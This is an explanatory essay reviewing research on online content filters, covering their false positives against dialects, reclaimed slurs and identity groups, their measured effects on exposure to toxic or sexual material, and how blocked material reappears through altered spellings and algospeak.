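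IFTAS, which supports volunteer moderators on social networks, still includes the Shutterstock list among its resources, with a warning about unintended consequences. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters on sentences from the web: the Shutterstock list, a list of slurs and two classifiers. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. The slur list flagged slightly fewer of the transgender mentions, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

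Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. This figure is weak evidence about filters in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and only two people judged them.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

A classifier can penalise a dialect without a blocklist, because it learns from people's labels. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise the research on this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Two of the three work for a company that sells safety software, though they tested only openly available systems. In a 2019 study they cite, tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was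 in the labels. A later study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Tweets in different dialects may also differ in topic, which makes them hard to compare. *Not Safe for All* (2026) avoids this problem by translating the same image-generator prompts into several dialects. One filter flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter caught less of the harmful material when it was in dialect, which can leave speakers of that dialect less protected.

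Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the text does contain the listed word. HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, includes both hateful and harmless uses of the same word, such as the insult "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights." The four classifiers in the original test judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses correctly, yet they almost never mistook friendly swearing for hatred. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers' training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

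A small moderation model from 2025, run on the same sentences, still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hatred to condemn it.

Researchers have also used a widely used toxicity service to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens. It rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults as a friendly way of learning to cope with hostility, but the service scored the insults as if they were sincere. Scoring words at face value also benefits the polite white nationalists Hemphill describes.

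### Text about a group

The most systematic evidence on text about particular groups comes from Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. They tested five moderation services on harmless text about nine groups: men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and people with disabilities. For each group they calculated

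suppression = share of harmless text about the group that the service flags / share of all harmless text that it flags.

A value of 1 means the service wrongly flags text about the group no more often than average, and 2 means it does so twice as often.

The researchers used about 544,000 comments, tweets and forum posts, and about 24,000 longer texts of the kind an AI system might read or write. Most of the longer texts were summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers relied on age ratings for these instead of paying people to label them. If a film is suitable for 13-year-olds, a summary of its plot should be too.

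The table shows the group that fared worst on each service. For Google and Perspective, the results compare typical scores for harmless text instead of the share of it flagged.

| Service | Comments and posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google | Non-Christians, 1.20 | Non-Christians, 3.58 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christians, 2.35 |
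| OpenAI | Non-Christians, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

The gaps are large, with Anthropic's model flagging about a quarter of the harmless longer texts about men. But men or white people did worst in five of the ten cases, so the errors did not fall consistently on minorities. In the comments and posts, the minority usually did worse than the corresponding majority, except on race. The pattern was less clear in the longer texts. Many of the wrongly flagged film summaries described violence, and the films about men may have had more of it.

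One of the collections avoids this problem because its short phrases differ only in the name of the group. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.6 times the overall rate and those with terms for straight people at 1.8 times, but hardly ever flagged phrases naming other groups. Anthropic's model wrongly flagged phrases naming white people most often, at about five times the overall rate. Which group's name triggers false positives evidently depends on the product.

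The services often flagged text for reasons that matched stereotypes. They tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christians as hate, but they flagged text about both gay and straight people as sexual.

Perspective had the smallest gaps overall, which Proebsting and colleagues credit to Jigsaw's long work on the problem. But they didn't measure how much harmful text the services missed, and Perspective missed a lot of implicit hatred in Hartmann and colleagues' tests.

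### Health information

School and library filters can keep teenagers from finding advice they would rather not ask an adult for. In a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Richardson and colleagues tested seven filtering products on health pages and pornography that a teenager might find by searching. On the least restrictive settings, the products blocked an average of 1.4% of the health pages and 87% of the pornography. On the strictest, they blocked 24% of the health pages and 91% of the pornography. The strictest settings therefore blocked about 17 times as many health pages, while the share of pornography blocked rose by only four percentage points.

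Those products are long out of date, but newer filters have the same problem. In 2024 The Markup reported that filters in American schools were blocking suicide-prevention sites and sex education.

### What removal does to a debate

Even a filter that made no mistakes could change a public debate, if people discuss some subjects more angrily than others. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this on 5 million American political tweets. They first used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Tweets with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so the whole debate forms a cloud of points. They then removed the toxic tweets and calculated how much the cloud had changed, using a standard formula called the Bhattacharyya distance:

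*D* = ⅛(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) + ½ ln(det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)).

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the centres of the cloud before and after the removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe its spread, and Σ is their average. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second when the spread changes.

About 3% of the tweets scored above 0.8 out of 1 on Perspective. Removing them changed the cloud about as much as deleting four of the debate's 67 topics at random, which would remove 6%. Removing the same number of tweets at random changed almost nothing. About 96% of the distortion was a change in the cloud's spread, because the remaining tweets were more alike. Tweets insulting politicians were the most likely to be removed, followed by tweets about racism and Donald Trump. Black Lives Matter was also among the worst-affected topics.

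Some of this distortion could come from the loss of swearing alone. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the toxic tweets politely. When they removed the polite versions from the debate, the distortion was only somewhat smaller, so the filter had been removing opinions and subjects as well as bad language.

They also tried replacing the originals with the polite versions. This distorted the debate less than removal did and cut the average toxicity of the rewritten tweets from 0.71 to 0.26. It helped least with the most toxic tweets, which often contain little except the insult. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting takes more resources than deletion, that users may find it manipulative, and that it does not address threats or defamation.

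A more basic difficulty is that *D* counts the loss of any opinion as a distortion, including a racist one, so a perfect filter for racism would appear to do damage. *D* doesn't measure how much harmless speech a filter removes. Rewriting does well on this measure partly because it preserves hateful opinions. One tweet thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality toward the Jews" and ended with an antisemitic curse. GPT-4o mini kept the thanks and replaced the curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic." The rewritten tweet is far closer to a Potemkin village than deletion would have been.

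### What it costs to block less

Defenders of filters reply that operators can fix most of these errors by adjusting thresholds, making exceptions and letting people appeal. All three can help, but the first two usually let more harmful speech through.

Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words on deliberately hard English sentences, some expressing hatred without slurs or swearing and others harmless but resembling hatred. The full list wrongly flagged 70% of the harmless sentences and missed 46% of the hateful ones. Removing very common words such as "people" cut the wrong flags to 53% but raised the misses to 61%. Both versions did badly, and the shorter list lowered one error rate by only slightly more than it raised the other.

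Loosening a school filter offered a much better tradeoff in 2002. Moving from the strictest settings to the least restrictive would have restored nearly all the blocked health pages while letting through only a little more pornography. A filter that is far too strict can stop blocking many harmless pages before it starts missing much of what it should block.

A better filter can reduce both wrong flags and misses, at least in languages it handles well. When Sabadin and colleagues replaced the small moderation model with a larger one from the same family, wrong flags in English fell from 41% to 26% and misses from 15% to 9%. In Arabic, wrong flags fell from 43% to 29%, but misses rose from 50% to 63%. Counting only wrong flags would make the change look like an improvement for Arabic speakers. It would also make the word list look perfect for Hindi written in Latin letters, where the list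 flagged none of the harmless sentences but also missed all the hateful ones.

An exception for a word can let through abuse along with harmless speech. Allowing "queer", for example, permits both the civil rights slogan and the insult. Exempting the names of groups is worse, because the word list caught implied hatred largely through terms such as "gay" and "black". Those terms also caused many of its false positives, so deleting them would reduce both false positives and correct detections. Exceptions for a known source are much safer. A school takes almost no risk by unblocking a suicide-prevention charity, provided that somebody notices the block.

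Proebsting and colleagues accept that AI companies have good reasons to err on the side of caution, since chatbots have produced text that endangered people. But they complain that public pressure focuses on the harmful text that gets through, while few people notice when a filter blocks a story by mistake.

Appeals should let the least harm through, because a post can stay hidden until a person has read it. But they are slow, and posts get most of their engagement early, so a post restored a week later has already lost most of its readers. Authors also can't appeal a block they don't know about, and Google didn't notify the owners of the 30 million pages that the Shutterstock list removed from C4.

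## Do filters reduce what people see?

A filter that removes some harmless speech may still be worth having if it spares people a lot of harmful speech. The second premise of the Potemkin-village objection is that filters don't do this. A filter's recall isn't enough to test that premise, because a filter works only where someone has installed it. A teenager with a well-filtered laptop can still look at a friend's phone.

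Whether filters reduce what people see seems to depend on the kind of filter. Surveys of families have found little or no benefit from filters at home, while experiments on social media have found that hiding toxic posts greatly reduces exposure to toxic content.

### Filters at home

Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), compared what young people reported seeing in homes with and without filters. Their first study used a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 in 25 European countries. Interviewers asked a parent whether the family used parental controls or other means of blocking websites. The child answered a confidential questionnaire about whether they had seen four kinds of sexual image in the past year, then sealed it in an envelope. The analysis covered 13,176 parent-child pairs.

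For the second study, the researchers surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, along with their parents, about the past six months. They registered their predictions and methods before collecting the data, so they could not pick the best-looking comparison afterwards.

The table shows the share of young people who had seen each kind of material.

| Images or video of | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Homes filtered per child spared | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
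|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| "Private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 39.1% | 39.4% |

The middle column adapts a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. If *p* is the share of children who see the material without a filter and *q* the share who see it with one, then

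homes needed = 1 / (*p* − *q*).

For any sexual material in Europe, the difference is 6.7 percentage points. If the filters caused the whole difference, about 15 families (1 / 0.067) would have to install one to keep one child from seeing such material in a year. For individual kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 to 77. Przybylski and Nash had wanted a number below 10.

In Britain, home filters showed no protective effect. The only clear difference was that more teenagers in filtered homes reported seeing violent pornography (64 of 470) than in unfiltered homes (31 of 444).

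The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018) attributes more than 99.5% of whether a young person saw sexual material to factors other than filters. That figure describes statistical variance, and it makes the European result sound worse than it is. In the same data, children in filtered homes were 29% less likely to have seen any sexual material.

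The number of homes that must install a filter to spare one child also depends heavily on how many children see the material. Children in filtered homes were about a third less likely to have seen violent pornography, a reduction similar to those in the other three categories, but so few children had seen any that sparing one would take 77 homes. Even a perfect filter would have needed 27 homes to spare one child, and so would have failed the researchers' test.

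Both surveys asked only whether a child had seen something at least once. Suppose a teenager would otherwise come across ten sexual images in a year, and a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each one. The chance that it blocks all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. About 65% of such teenagers would therefore still answer yes, even though the filter had blocked nine-tenths of the images overall.

The British survey was also fairly small. It is good evidence against the ten-point benefit the researchers were looking for, but a true reduction of two or three points could easily have produced the same figures. Their conclusion that filters are "entirely ineffective" is therefore stronger than the survey supports.

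### Why the surveys can't settle it

The deeper problem is that the families chose whether to have a filter. A parent who finds pornography on a child's phone may then install one, and the child will later report both the pornography and the filter. This would make filters look useless or even harmful, and might explain the odd British result for violent pornography.

Other differences between families make filters look more effective than they are. In the European survey, 29% of 11-year-olds had a filter at home but only 15% of 16-year-olds did, and the 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely to have seen sexual material. Even if filters had no effect, these age differences alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points in exposure between children with and without filters, assuming equal numbers at each age. That is nearly half the gap the researchers found.

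Assigning filters at random would remove both kinds of bias, because worried parents and older children would be about equally common in the two groups. Przybylski and Nash called for such trials. They also wanted future researchers to use technical measures to check whether a filter was running and what the child had opened, since their own data came entirely from what people reported.

Later research hasn't resolved the question. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, reviewed 40 studies of parental controls, 30 of which looked at outcomes. Of these, 17 found benefits, 12 found no change, six found that children lost opportunities such as access to educational content, and eight found harms such as family conflict, with some studies counted more than once. The benefits included better communication and time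 management as well as lower risk, so the tally is weak evidence about exposure in particular. The reviewers found little support for relying on parental controls alone.

They also cite tests of filtering software for the European Commission between 2013 and 2016, in which the products blocked pornography better than other harmful content and did poorly in languages other than English. A home filter meant to stop racism or the promotion of self-harm would therefore probably do worse than one meant to stop pornography in English.

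Randomised trials have tested how to get people to use filters, but not how much harmful material the filters then keep from them. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) describes a trial in which children signed up to a mock social media platform. When the option "don't recommend harmful content" was already selected, 69% kept it. In a similar trial with more than 3,650 British adults, Ofcom found that over seven in ten used the controls when the settings let them make detailed choices.

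### What gets past the filter on Roblox

Researchers can also look at what a filter lets through. Roblox is a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. It checks chat messages before they appear and replaces anything it blocks with hash signs. Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat window in four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and converted the video to text. This gave them 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 players. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 of them, about 4%.

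The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines and used a language model to pick out those that looked unsafe. They then read 440 of these blocks and judged 322 to be unsafe. Players had threatened, bullied and racially abused each other, and some had talked about killing themselves. The researchers also found grooming, in which someone wins a child's trust to exploit them.

In one exchange that the researchers classed as grooming, a player told another "I want to see you". The second player described the cars outside, they talked about addresses, and soon the first player wanted to meet that day. Roblox masked only one line. The recording doesn't show who the players were or whether either was an adult.

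Nearly every line of that conversation would be harmless in another context. Children often ask each other how old they are, where they live and which other apps they use, and a filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect the pattern these questions form together.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is grooming, and that four questions, about age, location, other apps and meeting up, are each five times as common in grooming as in ordinary chat. After one of these questions, the probability of grooming is about 0.5% (odds of 5 to 999). After all four, it is about 38% (odds of 5⁴ to 999) if the questions are independent. A filter that scores messages separately assigns each question a 0.5% risk and lets all four through. If the operator lowered the threshold enough to block them, the filter would stop about 200 innocent questions for every one that was part of grooming.

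Masking a word may also do little when the rest of the conversation makes the meaning clear. The researchers reproduce a racist exchange in which Roblox masked part of the last insult but left the earlier lines visible, where the same player had used the word "monkey" and the other player had called this racist.

Kaushik and colleagues recorded only what remained after moderation, so they can't say how much worse an unfiltered chat would be. If Roblox had removed nine-tenths of the abuse, two million messages would still contain plenty of examples. They also can't say how common the remaining abuse is, because when they tested their language model on 2,000 human-labelled blocks, only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe, and it missed 29% of the unsafe ones. Their study is strong evidence that Roblox's filter doesn't make chat safe for children, but it doesn't show that the filter barely lowers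 exposure.

### Hiding toxic posts at random

To measure how much a filter removes, researchers need two groups of people who differ only in whether they have the filter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, created two such groups without the platforms' help. In July 2022 they recruited 742 social media users, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. They told participants that it might improve their feeds but didn't mention toxic posts.

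For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw. It then hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks. It usually hid an item in less than half a second, and in a feed the next post moved up to fill the gap.

The extension relied mainly on Detoxify, a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1. The score predicts what share of people would call the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3.

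This removed 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show the treated group. What that group saw had an average toxicity score 73% lower than what the control group saw. With the hidden posts included, the two groups' feeds had almost identical scores, so the platforms' algorithms did not compensate by serving more toxic posts.

The same classifier chose which posts to filter and measured the 73% reduction, so any abuse it failed to recognise counts as harmless in both groups. The extension also worked only on computers, where participants reported spending about 60% of their Twitter time and 56% of their Facebook time. If their phones showed them equally toxic material, their total exposure on those platforms fell by a little over 40%. That is still a large reduction, and it makes premise 2 hard to maintain.

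The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no clear change on YouTube. The extension never hid anything they wrote, so the drop reflects a change in their behaviour. The researchers describe toxicity as contagious. This may be partly because people don't reply angrily to insults they haven't seen. Everyone else who read the participants' posts then saw less toxicity too, even without a filter.

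The filter also reduced participants' time on Facebook by 9% and the number of advertisements they saw there by 27%, which gives a platform a financial reason to filter less than it could. Participants spent 1.8 minutes more a day on other websites where the extension hid nothing, so they may have seen some toxic content there instead.

The range of subjects hardly changed. Of 26 topics, only personal finance and film and television took up a detectably different share of what people saw. This is more reassuring than Habibi and colleagues' finding that removing toxic tweets distorts political debate, but one side of an argument could easily disappear without changing the shares of such broad topics.

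### Deleting comments on Facebook

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied a filter that a platform runs itself. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the team had data on 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022.

Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement gives every comment a score. If the score is above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and readers can find it only by changing a setting to show all comments. If the score is above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the author.

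A comment that scores just below a threshold is much like one that scores just above it. Comparing what happens after each is therefore almost as good as an experiment. The comparison needs an adjustment, because Facebook also deletes some lower-scoring comments after users report them, and spares some higher-scoring ones. Crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion without making it certain, so the researchers calculated

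effect of a deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the threshold / change in the chance of deletion at the threshold.

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and later rule-breaking fell by 0.1 comments per thread, each deletion would have prevented 0.2 rule-breaking comments.

In threads that had no more than 20 comments so far, each deletion led to 0.95 fewer comments that Facebook later hid or deleted. Threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. The effect was almost as large when the researchers excluded other comments by the deleted comment's author, so other people were behaving better too. But these threads also ended up about 13 comments shorter, compared with an average of 28, so some of the improvement came from people commenting less. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads, where fewer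 people would have noticed any one comment.

Deleting comments also affected the people who wrote them. In the following week, those with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than people just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. Those whose comments had been deleted also commented less at first. After four weeks they were commenting at close to their usual rate, but still breaking the rules less.

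Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what anyone wrote afterwards, whereas hiding posts in the browser experiment made people's own posts less toxic. The difference in scale may explain this, since Facebook hid a single borderline comment, while the extension spent six weeks removing almost everything its classifier considered toxic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding still protects the people who would have read the comment. They also note that they could only compare deletion with hiding, because a comment just below the deletion threshold was usually hidden already, so the full effect of deletion could be larger than they measured.

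The study measures rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which limits what it can show about exposure. Someone who learned to phrase threats so that Facebook missed them would look the same as someone who had stopped making them. Facebook would have kept most of the counted comments away from readers anyway, so readers gain from the change in behaviour only if the comments that Facebook misses also became rarer. That seems likely, but nobody measured it.

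### Why a classifier may do better than a list

Both of these successful filters used classifiers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example "Women are not as smart as men", which contains no word that could reasonably go on a blocklist. The classifier Detoxify scored it 0.63, about twice the extension's threshold for hiding it.

A score also lets the operator choose a threshold that suits the action. The researchers chose 0.3 because the extension only hid posts from one reader, so they could accept more mistakes in order to catch far more of the toxic material. They suggest a stricter threshold for removing a post from a website or blocking its author. A word list offers much less room for adjustment, since a message either contains an entry or doesn't.

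Neither team tested a word list alongside its classifier, so the size of the classifiers' advantage is unknown, and it may be modest. Detoxify's makers warn that swearing can raise its scores too much, and Twitch's AutoMod missed most indirect hatred despite using machine learning.

### When less exposure doesn't help

Filters are meant to lower exposure on the assumption that exposure hurts people. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a similar extension on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. The extension ran for six weeks during the 2024 American election campaign and for another six weeks in 2025. It cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%, as measured by Perspective, which the extension also used to select what to hide.

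The participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Some of the control group had an extension that hid a similar amount of material at random, and their symptoms did not rise, so the increase came from losing toxic posts in particular.

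The researchers think the filter cut people off from their friends and political allies. Participants given the filter reported more loneliness, and the effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. Most of the hidden political posts that took a side agreed with the reader.

The result is surprising enough to need replication. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although the filter did not seem to affect who dropped out. The 2022 experiment found no significant change in well-being, but only about half of its participants answered the final survey.

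"Toxic" is also a broad category that includes both a friend's crude joke about a politician and a racist threat. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested hateful posts without swearing and sweary posts without hatred. People appeared to want more money to read the hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing made no such difference, and people found the sweary post more entertaining than a milder version. A filter that removed hatred but left swearing might therefore avoid some of the harm to mental health, but nobody has tried one in people's own feeds.

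## Where blocked material goes

The browser extension that sharply cut toxic content hid posts only on each reader's own screen, so the people who wrote them never knew. When a platform blocks a post openly, the author can reword it, take it to another site or turn it into a picture. The third premise of the Potemkin-village objection is that authors will do this, so blocked material comes back.

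Displacement occurs when blocked material or behaviour reappears in other words, places or forms. A user might change a spelling to get a post through, publish the original on a different website, or replace the text with an image or a sound. Material counts as displaced only if it exists because of the block. If a rival forum was already growing before a platform closed a hateful one, only the growth caused by the closure is displacement.

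### The net effect

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 harmful posts and, as a result, 400 similar posts appear somewhere else. If the new posts are as harmful as the old ones, total harm falls by 60%. It rises only if each new post does more than 2.5 times as much harm as the average post that the platform removed. More generally, if *n* posts disappear, *m* reappear, and each reappearing post does *k* times as much harm as a removed one,

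net reduction in harm = *n* − *km*,

where one unit is the harm done by an average removed post. The block reduces harm as long as *k* is less than *n*/*m*.

Evasion alone therefore doesn't prove that a filter has failed. A critic also has to show that nearly everything comes back, that what comes back is much worse, or some combination of the two. For example, if 900 of 1,000 blocked posts reappear, they need to be only about 11% more harmful to cancel the benefit.

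The value of *k* depends on who sees the post in its new setting. A racist joke that moves to an obscure website reaches fewer of the people it insults, which lowers *k*. A call for violence may do more harm there, because its remaining readers are more likely to act on it. A reworded post on the same platform probably does about as much harm as the original if readers understand the new words.

### Displacement of crime

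Criminologists were debating displacement long before social media existed. Critics of better locks, street lighting and security cameras said that burglars would simply go next door. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, with 574 observations of effects on other places, times, targets or types of crime. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell where the measures didn't apply, in 27%. Diffusion may occur because offenders don't know exactly which areas the cameras cover.

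Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to estimate a net effect on nearby areas. When crime moved in these cases, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

Benefits can spread online too. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that when Facebook deleted a comment from a short thread, other people in the thread also broke the rules less. But displacement could easily be more complete online than it is for burglary. A burglar has to find another house and risk arrest there, whereas someone whose comment is rejected by a filter can retype it in seconds, as some Roblox players did. The criminological reviews give us good reason not to assume that all blocked material comes back, but we can't tell from them how much comes back reworded.

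### Instagram's restricted tags

The best-known evidence that blocking words backfires concerns eating disorders. Some Instagram users share pictures and advice that present anorexia or bulimia as a reasonable way to live, and find one another through hashtags. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of these hashtags and added warnings and links to sources of help for others. Users could still post with the restricted hashtags.

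In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Users mostly abandoned the tags that Instagram had removed from search and adopted altered spellings. The researchers found 672 variants of 17 restricted tags, about 40 for each, and the variants became more elaborate over time. Posts with variants received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and they dealt more often with self-harm, isolation and suicide.

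The study doesn't establish that Instagram's restrictions made things worse, although the headline of Georgia Tech's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, ends with "It Makes It Worse". The study had no control group, such as similar tags that Instagram left alone, so nobody knows how many of these posts people would have made without the restrictions. The groups that used the variants were also often smaller than the original groups and largely separate from them. A post can get more likes in a small, enthusiastic group than in a large one even while the total audience shrinks.

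The darker content has a similar explanation. Suppose 1,000 posts a week use a certain tag and 200 of them mention self-harm. A restriction then drives away most of the casual users, leaving 400 posts a week under new spellings, 140 of which mention self-harm. The share of posts that mention self-harm has risen from 20% to 35%, but the number has fallen from 200 to 140. Anyone who compared only the shares would conclude that the restriction had made things worse.

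*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) partly made up for the missing control group by comparing the Instagram posts with 4,043 tweets that used the same tags or variants, because Twitter had not restricted any of the tags. After Instagram acted, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. The restrictions therefore probably caused much of the new spelling.

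The researchers measured how far a variant had moved from the original by edit distance, the smallest number of letters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. For example, turning "chair" into "chayre" takes one replacement and one insertion, a distance of two. Variants three or four changes from the original became more common after the restrictions, while the share of posts with variants only one change away fell slightly once the researchers allowed for how long each person had been posting. Some of these close variants were ordinary words. Two of the three most common were "bulimic" and the plural "eatingdisorders", which people may well have used without trying to evade a filter. The figure of 672 variants therefore overstates how many spellings users invented to get round Instagram's restrictions.

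New members led the change, using more distorted spellings in their first ten weeks than established members did. Individuals tended to return to standard spellings the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have been trying to prove that they belonged. But some apparent newcomers may have been old members whose accounts Instagram had closed, and who chose stranger spellings to avoid losing another.

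The follow-up study also weakens the finding about likes and comments. When the researchers compared posts by the same person and allowed for the number and subject of the tags, using a variant made no detectable difference to likes or comments. More distorted variants attracted slightly more likes but no more comments. Most of the 15% to 30% gap may therefore come from who used the variants and how many tags they added, rather than from the new spellings.

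None of this means the restrictions succeeded. De Choudhury, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that a search that once returned only the intended tag now offered dozens of uncensored alternatives, giving people more to look at. The researchers would have preferred Instagram to leave the tags searchable and show links to help organisations, or to suggest terms related to recovery. Their evidence shows that a word filter can push people into new spellings on a large scale, but it can't establish whether *m* was 100 or 1,000 for every 1,000 posts that the restrictions would otherwise have hidden.

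### Algospeak

Substitute spellings and code words are common enough on TikTok to have a name, "algospeak". The best-known example is "unalive", which people use instead of words such as "dead" or "suicide". Much of this vocabulary comes from people who don't mean any harm.

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) draws on interviews with 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada. The researchers found them by collecting 70 algospeak terms and searching for videos that used them. Most of the creators said that TikTok had penalised them by removing a video, stopping them from posting for a while or banning them. They said that all the penalised videos were harmless. One interviewee, a sex educator, used an emoji for part of the body so that TikTok would not treat a lesson as sexual content. Another reviewed books and disguised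 the word "murder" when describing plots. A third was a queer creator whose videos TikTok had removed as hate speech because they contained a reclaimed slur.

Several interviewees resented the effort of using algospeak. One complained of spending more time dodging the "little community guidelines bot" than making helpful videos. Others found the wordplay funny, and so did their audiences. A few doubted that anyone needed it, and one of them called it a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". TikTok doesn't explain why a video gets few views, so a creator can easily mistake an unpopular video for a suppressed one. If they are right, part of the vocabulary is a response to filtering that doesn't happen.

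The interviews can't show how most people use algospeak. The team excluded videos containing extremism, graphic violence or nudity, which removed many of the users a platform would most want to stop. Sixteen of the 19 creators were white, and all were between 19 and 32. In a 2024 interview with Yates, a science editor at the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects people whom society already marginalises. She calls users' response "linguistic self-censorship".

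The German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle also changes its wording on TikTok because the platform sometimes flags its videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. Its staff prefer to put symbols or numbers inside the normal word rather than use code words, which may make sense only in one language or group.

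Displacement of harmless posts, unlike that of harmful ones, is a benefit. If a filter wrongly blocks a video about preventing suicide and its maker gets it through with "unalive", viewers can see it again. Algospeak therefore reduces *c*, the harm a filter does directly, although it takes the speaker time and may confuse viewers who don't know the code. A count of evasive spellings that doesn't separate harmful posts from harmless ones is very weak evidence of whether a filter has failed.

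People also use coded language for harmful videos. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video platforms. The researchers found 13 types of code in the titles, captions, on-screen text or speech of at least 11% of the videos. The true share may be higher, since outsiders can miss a code. But as many as 89% of the videos reached teenagers without any disguise that the researchers recognised, so better detection of code words would not have stopped them.

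A platform can add each new term to its list, and users can then invent another. Each change takes users some effort, because a new term works only if the intended audience learns it. Once enough people have learned it, moderators can learn it too. Frequent changes may therefore keep out casual viewers while barely troubling a committed group. Something similar happens without software when a polite replacement for an insult gradually takes on the insult's meaning.

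### Pictures and sounds

Some of the TikTok creators thought the platform could detect their altered spellings, so they switched to emojis and gestures. One doubted that any filter would ever block a video because a man widened his eyes and nodded at the camera.

Pro-eating-disorder videos have changed in a similar way since the Instagram study. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), community members now also recognise one another's videos by certain images and sounds, whose meanings change quickly. A filter that reads only text can't detect these signals, and a classifier trained on old videos will miss newer signals. The paper proposes a way to collect better training data but doesn't measure how many of these videos exist because of text filters. People would probably have used more images and music on a video platform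 even without filters.

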